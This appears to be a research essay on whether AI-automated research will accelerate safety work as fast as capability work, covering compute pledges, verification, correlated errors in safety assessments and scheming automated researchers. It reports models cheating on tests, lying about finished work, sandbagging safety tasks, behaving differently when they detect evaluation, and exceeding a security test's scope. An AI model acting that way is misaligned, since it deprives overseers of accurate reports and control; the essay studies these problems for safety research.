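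Agent time could easily be split less evenly than staff, because it comes out of a company's computing budget. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally rose a hundredfold in six months. Whoever allocates compute now also decides how much automated labour each team has. Use already varies widely between individuals. The median researcher at OpenAI uses over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. A safety team that used agents like the median researcher would have about a twelfth as much automated labour per person as a capability team that used them like the top tenth. There is no public information on whether the real teams differ in this way.

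### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to that share. The company reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

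Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, but Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team's real share was around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a later New Yorker report cited by Tech Brew. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI described the pledge as 20% for AI safety, which would let it count safety work outside the team.

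The wording made the promise hard to enforce. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. Under the last reading, a share of 1–2% in the first year would not have broken the promise.

The pledge also covered a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of the starting amount is only 2.5% of the total after three years. A company could therefore keep this promise, even on its most generous reading, while s fell steadily.

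Kahn's sources also thought the team had depended on Sutskever, the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for its compute. Most said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the public promise did little to protect the team's compute once managers wanted the chips for something else.

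### Reserving labour or new models for safety

A better-drafted pledge could set a floor under s by promising a percentage of current resources, measured every quarter and counting agent time as well as chips for experiments. A floor of 5% would only stop s from falling as automated labour grows, which is the case Greenblatt describes. A floor of 20% would make the ratio of safety labour to capability labour several times what it is at 5%, but would put a leading company at the disadvantage worked out above. A law or an agreement that bound every company would remove most of that disadvantage. It would also give companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, which would be hard to police because the two overlap, as Gan points out.

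Another option is to let safety researchers use each new model before capability researchers do. This improves safety's automated labour and need not change s. If C doubles every six months and full pass-through holds, a two-month head start makes safety's automated labour 26% more productive relative to capability's. This has about the same effect as raising the safety share from 5% to 6.2%. In the AI Futures Project's example, where capability researchers use models nine months old, the advantage is a factor of 2.8, equivalent to a safety share of about 13%.

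A head start, like any lag between the two fields, matters more as the loop speeds up, an advantage that a fixed share lacks. But capability researchers would have to wait for their best tool, so competition makes this proposal harder to adopt too. Safety researchers would also be relying on the model that people have had the least time to test.

The effect of reserving a new model for safety research depends a good deal on what capability researchers do in the meantime. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing power for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.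 OpenAI concludes that compute will naturally flow to other uses when new controls come in. If a company kept its newest model for safety research and changed nothing else, most of the displaced capability work would probably continue on older models. To raise s, the company would also have to specify where the freed chips go.

These commitments mean little unless someone can check them, which requires knowing what fraction of automated research labour goes to safety research. OpenAI's report on agent use does not include this figure. Anthropic's 6% comes closer, but it covers only one week of computing power, so it cannot show a trend. A useful series would give the safety share of agent-workdays over several generations of models, alongside the same share for human labour, with a separate category for work that serves both safety and capabilities. If the safety share held steady or rose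 while total automated labour multiplied, allocation would not be the reason safety falls behind. If the share fell, Dickens would have been, if anything, too optimistic.

Measuring the share of automated labour that goes to safety looks feasible, since OpenAI already classifies its agents' output by phase and could add a label for purpose. The company also thinks the law should require AI developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and the same reports could include the safety share. Outsiders may soon be able to check it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that METR and three other organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, but it does not list the division of research labour among the subjects they will evaluate.

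## How well safety research can be checked

Verification means finding out whether a research result is correct and useful. Without it, giving safety researchers a fair share of AI agents does little good. If verification is easier in capability research, automated researchers will speed that field up more, however a company divides its labour. In the two-equation model, that would mean a lower q or a γ below 1.

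### How easy checking speeds up research

Quick, reliable checks raise the research multiplier in at least two ways. First, they provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs for each of a model's attempts. For example, a program that measures how fast code runs can score millions of attempts without anyone looking. Second, Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers who can evaluate results gain even without training on them, because they can try different ways of setting up the work and keep the ones that improve it.

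A check can also pick out the best of many attempts. Suppose that 2% of an automated researcher's ideas work. A batch of 100 ideas then has an 87% chance of containing at least one that works, which a perfect check will find. Without a check, an idea picked at random has a 2% chance of working. With a mediocre check, which passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, only about 16% of the ideas that pass will work. Generating more ideas doesn't improve that percentage, so cheap AI labour is worth much more where the check is good.

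If a test can settle whether a result is right, people can use the result at once. Otherwise someone has to review it first. By Amdahl's law, if people must review every project and a review takes a tenth as long as doing the project without AI, AI can make research at most ten times as fast.

Human review also falls further behind as agents multiply. Lermen projects that, if the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing capacity, the ratio of their output to what people can read will rise about a hundredfold between September 2026 and September 2030. This widening gap is the clearest reason to expect a γ below 1 in any field that depends on human reading. AI reviewers could remove the limit if people had good reason to trust them. But a reliable, aligned AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is meant to produce, so Lermen doubts safety researchers can count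 on having one.

### Scores for capability and scores for safety

One of the ready-made capability scores Lermen has in mind is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. The strongest publicly reported model solved around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models solved more than 85% by early 2026. Lermen sees no comparable score for honesty, not seeking power, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), which are hard to define, let alone score.

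A model might also pass an honesty test by pretending to be honest, whereas pretending to be good at mathematics wouldn't help it pass a hard mathematics exam. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, while probes of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being in a test, the model misbehaved modestly more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on that representation.

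Capability scores also have weaknesses. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on the coding tasks that matter most to capability research, for example by getting around the tests meant to check their code. People usually discover this cheating when they try to use the code, but there is no comparably obvious point at which they would discover that a model only appears honest.

Some safety properties have scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points to public benchmarks for deception and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. It contrasts these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists other tasks with a numerical result, including auditing games, in which researchers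 look for a flaw that someone has deliberately put into a model. People can give such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. But people must still decide which numbers are worth raising, and frmsaul doubts that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, can be scored at all.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, attributes the difficulty to alignment researchers having to show that a system won't do something, even when circumstances change or an adversary tries to make it. Capability researchers, by contrast, show that a system can do something.

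Showing that a model rarely misbehaves can take far more evidence than showing that it has become more capable. A few hundred test problems are enough to show that a new model solves 60% of them where the old one solved 50%. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent trials with no failures. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of situation tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

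This burden falls mainly on the overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. Much of the research behind the assessment makes ordinary positive claims. For example, if a team reports that its lie detector catches more lies than the previous one, other researchers can test both.

However, researchers may not check safety work even when they can. Navaie examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. Navaie also didn't examine capability papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is checked less often. It does suggest that some of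 the difficulty in checking safety research comes from the field's habits, which are easier to change than the nature of its questions.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The table gives a capability example and a safety example of each kind, most taken or adapted from his essay.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Capability example | Safety example |
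|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a number up | A numerical score | Reducing a model's error when it predicts internet text | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a training method fails on larger models | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and argument | Judging an overall plan for building human-level AI | Judging an argument that a future system will be safe |

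Research is conceptual in this sense if no experiment or proof is available when people need to judge it, regardless of how much original thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. A question can also change categories. Early arguments about whether AI systems would deceive their trainers were theoretical, but researchers can now test parts of them on real models.

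Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research looks like normal science. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it kept cheating but hid its intentions. People may disagree about what such a result means, but their interpretations often lead to different predictions, which they can test. Alignment researchers can also look inside the system they are studying and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which biologists can't. Carlsmith therefore expects this part of alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as physics, biology, or certain parts of capability research.

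He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a weak record of settling questions in philosophy, futurism and politics. Alignment researchers need to do a fair amount of it to identify threats, choose strategies and combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. It argues that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that AI could therefore produce misleading safety assessments without any intent to sabotage them.

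In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) agrees that empirical alignment research is the easier part to automate. It requires much the same abilities as capability research, so AI systems will probably become good at both at about the same time. For this part of safety work, γ should therefore be close to 1.

Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work. Researchers now design measures and run experiments as parts of the same project, and the design is often the hardest part. An agent can't raise an honesty score until someone has built a test that measures honesty, and there is no clear way to tell whether a new test does. If the test is poor, training a model to score well on it could leave the model less aligned than training it according to people's best judgement would.

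How far hard-to-check work holds safety research back depends on how much of it each field contains. Suppose people have to do 20% of safety research themselves, because nobody can verify AI's work on it, but only 5% of capability research. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, capability research speeds up by a factor of 6.9 and safety research by 3.6. If AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the factors are 16.8 and 4.8. The ratio between the two speedups grows from 1.9 to 3.5, but it can never exceed 4, because human work limits both fields and its share is four times as large in safety research.

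The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that a larger share of agents would hardly help a safety team in this position, because at a hundredfold speed-up, the part of the work that people do takes up about 96% of the team's time. The team would gain far more from additional people who could do that part well.

### Whether alignment is harder or only hard

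In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argued that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. People can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures, such as the revenue AI earns or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, even though benchmarks can mislead. For alignment they have only human judgement, which may be faulty. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, whereas an alignment failure could be permanent.

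Wei Dai argues that this difference may simply be a fact about the two fields. If so, working harder at automating alignment won't remove it, and those who worry least about it will advance capabilities fastest. Wei Dai therefore favours laws and social norms that slow capability research. Carlsmith replied that capability research may very well be easier to automate, and that restraint matters even if people manage to automate alignment.

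Revenue arrives late and depends on prices and marketing as well as on the model, so it can't show a researcher which of fifty changes to a training run helped. It is more useful for exposing bad benchmarks. If a company spends a year raising a score that has little to do with what customers want, it will notice when the model doesn't sell. A company with a bad test for honesty may get no such warning, because a model that deceives people well enough to pass the test can also satisfy customers.

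John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that normal science relies on conceptual work much more than Carlsmith's categories suggest. Wentworth had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two figures and conclude that biology is messy. Wentworth believed one measurement relied on an unstated false assumption about what it was measuring. Noticing that kind of mistake takes conceptual thought, and he expected some alignment experiments to contain similar mistakes.

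Carlsmith agreed that scientists need to think conceptually, but said his categories concern how people evaluate an idea once they have it. If an AI suggested that the two experiments had measured different things, biologists could probably design an experiment to test whether it was right.

Wentworth answered that people can check the ideas an AI offers but not whether it has left any out. If he asks an AI whether an analysis is missing a key idea, he can usually check any idea it names, but he has no way to confirm a reply that the analysis looks good. He had already seen models approve work that contained a basic confusion. A developer could train an AI to produce insights that pass every check and still not know whether the AI was missing many others.

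In reply, Carlsmith compared this with asking an AI for a new design to replace the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A company can test any design the AI proposes, but it can't tell whether the AI has overlooked a better one. Carlsmith didn't see why the problem should be very different for alignment, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding ideas back. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than capability research, and he thought general pessimism about training methods applied to both. Wentworth roughly agreed, and added that if reinforcement learning fails to make AI good at conceptual work, he expects it to fail for normal science too.

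Carlsmith's standard is the right one for judging the symmetry objection, because a difficulty that slows both fields equally doesn't change their relative speed. But his comparison works better for finding new ideas than for declaring a system safe. If an AI overlooks the best new architecture, the company can still improve its models by using the second best. If an AI overlooks a way for a model to deceive its testers, they may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. An omission can therefore do more damage to a safety assessment than to capability research, although this asymmetry applies to only part of safety research.

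### How far capability research can go on checkable tasks

Capability research also involves work that is hard to check, and AI is bad at such work in any field. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They add that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks, so good results may overstate AI's research ability.

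Their evidence includes an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' version as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

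The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started with ideas close to the original researchers'. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed course. The reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, though it mixed the serious ones with minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, and that using its verdicts as a reward in training could then lead to quick progress. But they can't tell whether this reviewer was any good, because one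 that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts.

The sample is small, at two papers, partly because thorough grading takes experts days, which also shows how slow it is to verify open-ended research. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but newer models may do better.

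The experiment didn't compare safety with capability research, and poor judgement about research would slow open-ended work in either field. Which field it would slow more depends on how far capability researchers can get with checkable tasks alone. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect rapid progress where success is verifiable, such as in making AI systems faster and cheaper to run, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress in AI generally.

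If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, capability research, like much of safety research, will have to wait for AI to become good at open-ended work, and the two fields may stay fairly close. If they are wrong, and developers can build far more capable systems mainly by raising scores, much of safety research will still have to wait but capability research will not. The fastest forecasts of AI progress assume that hill-climbing on measurable tasks is enough, and the symmetry objection is weakest if that assumption holds.

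### Whether commercial demand will improve checking

Carlsmith takes some comfort in many industries having the same problem. Companies would like AI to design products, plan business strategy and find treatments for cancer. They can't get good work from it if they can't recognise good work, so they have a strong reason to pay for better ways to evaluate its output. Carlsmith argues that by the time AI can do the work of leading biologists, people should have evaluation methods that also work for empirical alignment research.

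Some of these methods, known as scalable oversight, use AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. For example, two AI systems might argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, or people might divide a long evaluation into small parts and give some of them to AI. Other methods examine the AI that did the work. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a model on the easiest problems and test it on the next level. The result is some evidence of how the model will do on the hardest problems, unless it detects that nobody can check its answers and behaves differently.

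Researchers can test many of these methods by experiment. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding readers who miss them, and seeing whether AI help lets those readers find them. Automated researchers could run large numbers of these experiments, so progress on the checkable part of alignment research could make the conceptual part easier to check. He thinks this is the most promising way to automate the whole field. The approach requires that methods that help people find planted mistakes also help them find mistakes nobody knows about yet.

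The commercial argument has several limits, some of which Carlsmith raises himself. Companies may automate capability research long before biology, in which case better checking would arrive after much of the acceleration. They may also never solve the checking problem directly, and instead train AI on tasks with clear scores until its general ability carries over to everything else. AI might then need to be much more powerful, with a higher risk of scheming, before it became useful for alignment research.

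Businesses may not even need to evaluate an AI's work if they can wait and reward the outcome. Another participant in the discussion under Carlsmith's essay imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising it a reward if it turned the money into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before paying out, so that lawyers and accountants could look for wrongdoing, and would not have to judge any of the AI's business decisions. Carlsmith had already noted in the essay that such rewards come slowly and that there are few of them to train on. The participant replied that people reached the moon without first practising on other moon landings, so a capable enough AI might not need many examples either. If that is right, companies could automate much of the economy without learning how to check the kind of research whose worst failure would be too dangerous to wait for.

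Commercial demand is weakest for conceptual work specific to alignment. A drug company will pay to know whether an AI's work in biology is sound, but has little use for a better definition of corrigibility. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, which will come with automated capability research anyway, and would focus on automating conceptual work instead. That could include collecting examples of good conceptual research to train models on and building benchmarks for conceptual ability. The benchmarks would give AI developers a score to improve, but only if the people building them could recognise good conceptual research.

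## What undetected errors do to automated safety research

Weak checks slow a field down and let mistakes through. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI argue that such mistakes could be catastrophic in automated safety research. They argue that even AI researchers with no hidden aims could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, and that a company could then deploy a dangerous system in the belief that it was safe.

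This version of the verification argument is the hardest to answer because it relies on so few assumptions. It does not require a scheming AI to sabotage the research. It also excludes the case where researchers find no way to align the next system, since they would then at least know they had failed.

### From indirect tests to a safety assessment

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and AI agents assess the overall safety of each new generation of agents by estimating how likely it is that the new agents are not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agents' research.

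A useful assessment must be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred systems with an estimated 1% risk of scheming should turn out to be scheming. The estimated risk must also be low, because even a calibrated estimate of 30% would be a reason not to deploy.

Nobody can safely measure this risk directly, because that would mean putting the AI where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much a result from an artificial test reveals about the real system.

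That decision is a fuzzy task. People can easily check an AI's answers on some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though they can't state an exact rule for doing them. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. If human graders share a wrong belief about which experiments are informative, an AI that learns from their grades will pick up the same belief.

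Work that looks well defined also requires such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result. At first, people would make the larger decisions. Later, agents would design the measures themselves, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that tried to improve scores on it.

Even when individual studies are sound, people can combine them wrongly. For example, a main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and the results of alignment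 tests. Anthropic judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four would go wrong for different reasons, but much less so if one mistaken belief could undermine them all.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

The difference can be large. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the next system is scheming. They run ten studies, and all come out favourable. A study always gives a favourable result for a safe system, but does so only half the time for a scheming system.

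If the studies are independent, a scheming system passes all ten with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that a system that passes all ten is scheming is then 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false they come out favourable whatever the system is like. A scheming system now passes all ten with a probability of

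0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the system is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is more than ninety times the first answer, although the results are the same.

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

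When the studies share an assumption, the second ten barely reduce the risk, and no number of further studies would bring it below 9%. Other kinds of work would help much more. If new evidence cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 5%, the risk after ten studies would be just under 5%. If five of the studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would be 1.6%.

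A safety multiplier of 100 could turn ten studies into a thousand, but if they all shared the assumption, the risk would still be 9%. A company that measured its safety knowledge S by counting studies would see full pass-through while learning hardly anything new.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, the theory that a language model behaves like a character it learned to portray in training. They add that the links between studies can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

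Many current safety tests share the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. But cheema finds little or no estimate of whether this recognition makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results. Anthropic's August report does list as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

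Capability researchers rely on shared assumptions too. They may favour a new training method on the evidence of ten small experiments, all of which depend on the assumption that results on small models carry over to large ones. If the assumption is false, the company finds out when it trains a large model.

### Why people may miss more of an AI's errors

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's errors may be harder to find.

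Training on human approval pushes an AI to produce work that looks right. Suppose an AI's research contains 20 serious errors, of which reviewers would notice 10. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes 9 of those 10 and none of the others. The reviewers see 90% fewer errors, but the total has fallen only from 20 to 11, and they will miss 10 of the 11 that remain. The research is better than before, but the reviewers are now in danger of trusting it far more than they should.

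An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise an AI-written test from features that a human reviewer would never think to check.

Agents that run on the same model share weights and training data, so they are more likely to make the same errors than separate human teams are. An AI reviewer may make those errors too, and Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

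The volume of AI research also makes connections between studies harder to spot, besides taking people time to read. The solution to aligning a superhuman system might rest on arguments that no human can follow, and then more time and care wouldn't help a human reviewer find errors in them. This last reason is the most speculative, and it applies more to later systems than to present ones.

None of this shows that AI research will contain more errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could. But an AI's omission has already left a gap in real safety work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed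 a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and staff noticed the gap only in August, while putting together material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and the designers of this one already knew what those four looked like.

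### What the newest models still get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues cite results from April 2026 as evidence that models already misreport their work on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results from the same month, reports that telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat only reduced its cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%.

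Newer models do much better on tests of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, describes a test built from extremely hard hacking problems. OpenAI hid a second copy of the prize in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the equipment in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another test, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol made misleading claims about its own capabilities at a rate of 12.2% in a test for such claims, compared with 4.2% for Astra.

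Anthropic's models have improved too. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June system card, in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These tests all differ, so the numbers don't form a single trend.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suspects that Astra's good results partly reflect its reasoning about how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in one test doesn't establish that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere. When the company replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But the gap in misbehaviour flags was just as wide when OpenAI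 left out every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, so much of the improvement is probably real.

Errors of judgement seem to be going away more slowly. In September, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace scarce experts in biology. The weaknesses it found included poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November assessment of the next version, which still reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cites work that is only superficially relevant and overrates the novelty of minor variations.

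These findings come from biology, and alignment research may differ. But they fit the worry about optimisation pressure, since lying about having finished a task is much easier to penalise in training than overrating a result. They also fit the simpler explanation that good judgement is hard to learn. Either way, a falling rate of blatant cheating is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted to combine evidence about safety.

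### Errors that allow a second attempt

Science progresses despite bad individual judgement because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. It works very well in capability research, since every new model is a test of the ideas that went into it.

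Safety researchers can also correct themselves, as long as failures are small enough to survive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "very low". In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the risk higher, at "low". The company revised its assessment in response to events, though this doesn't prove that the June rating was wrong, because minor incidents are compatible with a very low chance of catastrophe.

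That process can't be relied on once a system is capable enough to cause irreversible harm or to stop people from correcting it. Suppose each generation of AI has a 5% chance of a serious undetected mistake in capability research, and a 5% chance that the safety assessment clears a dangerous system. Over ten generations, capability researchers can expect to repeat half a generation's work. If clearing a dangerous system always leads to permanent disaster, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reducing that chance to below 1% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per generation. An error rate that barely delays capability research could therefore be far too high for safety research.

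The assumption that disaster always follows is deliberately pessimistic. Monitoring and other safeguards may catch a dangerous system after a company starts using it, and Anthropic relies on them in its August report. But Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if misalignment is pervasive and nobody has noticed it, which is when the assessment has failed most completely.

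A wrong safety result can also be worse than no result. A company that knows its evidence is poor may keep a new system under tight restrictions, whereas one with a convincing but wrong assessment has a reason to lift them. Capability mistakes usually just waste time and money. The two-equation model leaves this out. S can only rise in it, and it doesn't distinguish what a company knows from what the company believes it knows.

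### When the automated researcher is scheming

So far we have assumed that the AI is trying to do the research well. A scheming AI would have reason to do safety research badly, because good safety research might expose it or help people change its aims. It would have much less reason to do capability research badly, since more capable AI might serve its aims and poor work would show up in the scores.

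Scheming could therefore hold down the safety multiplier while the capability multiplier kept rising. Assigning more copies of the same AI to safety work wouldn't fix this. Using copies as reviewers wouldn't fix it either, because they might well share the scheming model's aims. People would also be relying on the AI's research to find out whether AI systems like it are scheming.

It is unclear how well developers could detect a model that covertly underperforms on purpose. Transformer reports that OpenAI admitted it would probably fail to catch Astra doing this, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who fears that it is already happening on safety tasks. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. But it rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected,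 so the lack of findings is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

How much this asymmetry matters depends on how likely scheming is, and people disagree widely about that. The argument about honest errors does not depend on scheming.

### Whether better training or oversight could solve it

One reply is that human safety research has the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human-written assessments also contain undetected errors. Since no assessment is perfect, the fair comparison is between automated research and what people would produce by themselves, perhaps in a hurry and with far fewer experiments.

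Developers can also test an AI researcher in ways that would be impractical with people. They can hide errors in a body of papers, count how many the AI finds, and repeat this thousands of times. They can also give it the records of a finished project whose results came out after the AI's training data ends, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of both kinds. Such tests would give an error rate for known mistakes, which few human research groups could provide.

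If Carlsmith is right that people can evaluate empirical alignment research much as they evaluate other normal science, most individual studies could be sound. That would help less with the final step, where people have to decide what all the studies show together. Empirical work can still help with that step by testing a shared assumption directly, which in the example above helped more than any number of additional studies would have.

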